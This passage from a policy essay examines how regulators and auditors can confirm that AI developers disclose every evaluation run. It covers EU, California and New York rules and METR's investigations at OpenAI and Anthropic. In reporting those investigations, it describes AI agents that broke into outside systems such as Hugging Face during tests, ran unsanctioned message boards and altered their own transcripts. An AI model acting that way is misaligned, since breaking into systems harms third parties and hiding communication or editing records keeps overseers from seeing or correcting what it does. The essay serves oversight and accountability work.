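The Act doesn't require developers to list every run. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Companies that sign it promise to send the AI Office a report on each new model by the time they release the model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, explain how the developer ran and scored each test, and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

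"All results" is close to what a regulator needs, but the developer decides which results are relevant. If it thinks a broken test caused a bad run, it could leave the run out and believe it had complied. Five samples are also too few to reliably catch rare behavior. If a model did something dangerous in 10 of 1,000 tasks, five random transcripts would have only about a 5% chance of including any of the ten. The Code also calls for any individual transcripts that matter for understanding a risk, and the AI Office can request more samples. But the developer draws the samples, so the AI Office has to trust that they are random.

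The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. It can demand the documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, it can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

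The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaking the rules, refusing access to the model, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. The Commission only has to prove negligence, not intent.

Officials and their experts must protect trade secrets and may request only what they strictly need. The regulator can read the records directly, which reduces the need for zero-knowledge proofs, but the developer has to trust the officials not to leak what they read.

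Incomplete answers are punishable, so the wording of a request matters a lot. If the Commission asks for "your biosecurity evaluations", a developer might send only the finished ones. The Commission would do better to ask for every run on any version of the model between two dates, including aborted runs, with a signed statement that there were no others. Leaving out a run would then make the answer false, even if the run was never logged.

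The Commission's power to test the model also makes hiding a bad result less useful, because the official test might find it too. Testing is best at catching behavior the model shows often. It doesn't help with variants the developer has discarded, and it could easily miss an attack that succeeds once in a hundred attempts. The articles on general-purpose models don't mention unannounced searches of a company's offices, which EU competition investigators can carry out.

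### Whether research tests count

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. This exemption could determine which runs a complete set of records must include.

The question became urgent after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during tests. The Next Web, citing Euronews, reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that, because of the exemption, the Act does not cover such tests.

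There are good arguments against reading the exemption that widely. The Act's preamble calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's release, and the required documentation covers the testing process. Neither would make much sense if every test before release were exempt. A more natural reading is that developers can test freely before release, but once they release a model, they must document how they tested it.

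Even on that reading, the legal duties might not cover a model that never goes on the market. For example, about 95% of the agents involved in the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran on an internal OpenAI model, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI told METR that it never meant to release that model as a product.

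The exemption doesn't cover tests "in real world conditions". The Act defines these as trials of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, so an accidental break-in at Hugging Face may not count as one.

Suppose a developer does 45 evaluation runs, 15 on the version it releases and 30 on versions it drops. If the legal duty covers only released models, 15 records are a complete set, but if it covers all development, the developer has to disclose all 45. A cryptographic proof would work equally well for either rule. Chatbot Arena's disclosure rule, like the narrower duty, left out unreleased models.

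### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before releasing such a model, these developers must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, normally every three months. These summaries could cover models that are exempt under EU rules.

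SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments have brought it close to California's law, but developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

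Both states ask mainly for summaries, which makes it easier to leave out a run. A summary that reports only the best of 27 runs might be misleading enough to break the law, but a prosecutor would first have to learn about the other 26.

### What a penalty is worth as evidence

A legal duty gives the regulator some reason to believe that the records are complete even when nobody checks, because a developer that leaves one out risks a fine. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the fine and the chance of being caught.

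Say a developer has a turnover of €20 billion, so the maximum EU fine is €600 million. Reporting a bad run would delay a release and cost it €60 million. If the developer cares only about money, hiding the run pays off when the chance of being caught and fined in full is below 10%. Under California's law, a single $1 million fine wouldn't outweigh a loss of that size even if the developer were certain to be caught. Lawsuits and lost customers could cost far more than the fine.

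The regulator also has to be willing to use its powers. The FDA, for instance, had not fined anyone for missing trial results as of July 2026. Sensors and network taps would probably miss a single run, so the chance of catching one depends mostly on people inside the company.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in provides the best public account of what outsiders can learn from inside an AI company. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026.

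OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the agents' use of similar unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and their breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. The investigators could have answered all seven questions correctly and fully and still missed most of what a regulator would want to know.

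On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This search would have missed any agent that took part without leaving those signs. METR asked how OpenAI had built the datasets and pointed out gaps in two drafts of its report. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule. It supplied every transcript that came from the two models it had identified, was from the same test and dates, and mentioned the main message board, for a total of 1,196. The two sets overlapped, so together they contained roughly 1,300 transcripts.

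The investigators then tested whether this set was complete by checking it against their copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. If OpenAI had withheld a lot of transcripts, many of the sampled messages would have had no matching transcript.

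This check is likely to find large gaps but can easily miss small ones. If missing agents had written 1% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would contain none of theirs 37% of the time. Both sets of records also came from OpenAI. The investigators couldn't search its systems directly and relied on its word that the transcripts were unredacted, though they saw no sign of redaction.

Most transcripts in the fuller dataset still lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and the copy of the board didn't cover every place where agents had communicated. METR estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

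METR also found that the agents under test had altered some of the transcripts. Inside access can't repair those transcripts afterwards, and a commitment would only preserve the altered version. Records have to be secured as they are made, on a system the tested model can't reach. The logging system could hash each step as it happens and send the hash outside the company, or the log could be kept in secure hardware like Google DeepMind's.

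Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people couldn't have read them all in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the model was partly reviewing its own actions. METR acknowledges that Sol made mistakes and that METR couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the model.

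OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from the basic scope and terms of the investigation. It allowed 30 word-for-word extracts from the models' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had over 100. METR could say whether important information was missing, and it said that none was, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR was also aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, a concern tax inspectors don't have because they don't need an invitation. METR admits that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

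### What Anthropic's public reports left out

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models and keeps fuller versions private. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the private version of the August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public report could therefore give too good an impression of the monitoring even if every statement in it was true.

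Jurkovic and colleagues saw more than the public did, but they worked only from what Anthropic had written down. If the private report had omitted a run, they would probably not have noticed.

A second pair of METR reviews, in November, drew on much more material, including internal data and interviews with staff. METR wanted to know how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

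METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fewer such gaps. It stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, none of the companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how a true statement can mislead. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. That is below 2, so a proof that the public statement was correct would have passed.

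That small difference affected a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Records the developer hadn't found

A developer can also leave out something it doesn't know about. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from tests where it believed a model might have reached the internet.

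Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million, which Anthropic's Claude model examined more closely. Claude found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

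If Anthropic had sworn in July that its list was complete, it would have made an honest mistake. A penalty for lying doesn't prevent such mistakes, but preparing for an outside review exposed this one. A committed log would have helped if it had recorded which tests had internet access. But Anthropic had wrongly believed that these tests had none, so the log might have been wrong about their access too.

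### How much an audit can rule out

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mostly assess one system. At AAL-2, which is the near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors get more confidential information and a view of the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

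The levels don't refer specifically to missing evaluation runs, but it's possible to work out roughly what each would say about them:

| Level | What the auditor could probably say about omissions |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | "The records we received look right." A missing run would probably go unnoticed. |
| AAL-2 | "We compared the records with other company data and found no gaps." Some runs could still be missing. |
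| AAL-3 | "We checked most of this without relying on the company's word." A well-hidden run could still be missing. |
| AAL-4 | "No run that matters is missing." Unimportant ones could be. |

Even AAL-4 does not prove that the log contains every run. But a regulator might accept a few trivial omissions if it could be sure that nobody had hidden a successful break-in.

METR's work at OpenAI seems to fall between the first two levels. The investigators saw unredacted transcripts and questioned staff, but they depended on datasets that OpenAI assembled, and they looked at one incident instead of the whole company.

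Auditors also need claims they can check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but was giving a personal view. An auditor can check the claim that a developer did 43 runs and the model passed 41 of them, but it's much harder to audit the claim that a model is unlikely to escape human control, because there is no settled method for measuring that risk.

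### Who the auditor depends on

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, the team's six members can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

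Gyges (2026) had already concluded in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can end their arrangement whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no money from the companies but accepts free use of their models, worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to an organisation whose main donors are investors in Anthropic.

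Gyges overstates some of this. METR used the free credits at OpenAI to analyse OpenAI's data, and it has published unfavourable conclusions about Anthropic's monitoring and thresholds. But Gyges is right about developers' power to end access, and METR's worry about discouraging future invitations supports the point.

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests several ways to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and a separate body would audit the auditors. In some cases, regulators would also receive the unredacted report, which would help a lot with withheld evidence.

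A government can also demand information without a company's consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. But whoever writes a subpoena has to know what to ask for.

### Employees as witnesses

People can reveal runs that no document mentions. The investigators at OpenAI spoke to nine researchers in some depth. Several researchers told them that the models had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period OpenAI had put in scope. The transcripts they had, nearly all from 7 July or later, could not have shown this. (OpenAI also mentioned the earlier message boards in a conference talk.)

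The EU's whistle-blower rules have protected employees who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. California bans retaliation for reporting concerns against staff whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious risks, and its largest developers must give those staff an anonymous way to report. An engineer who works on something else and sees a bad result may not have the same protection.

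If 20 people know about a hidden run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the spot-check formula gives a 64% chance that at least one does. With only two people, the chance is about 10%. But colleagues influence one another, so 20 frightened employees may all stay silent.

There will also likely be fewer witnesses as AI does more of the work. The test behind the Hugging Face attack launched tens of thousands of agents, far more than anyone could watch. If AI agents start a run, score it and discard the result, there may be nobody to interview about it.

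Witnesses can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so it helps if the developer can prove whether a committed log contains the transcript a witness hands over. The proof is valid regardless of the auditor's relationship with the company, and it remains valid if the company cancels the auditor's access.

Each time the developer publishes a new root, the regulator could also require a named executive to sign a statement that the log contains every run within the agreed scope. The signature wouldn't prove that the log was complete, but it would give an engineer who knew about a missing run a specific false statement to report.
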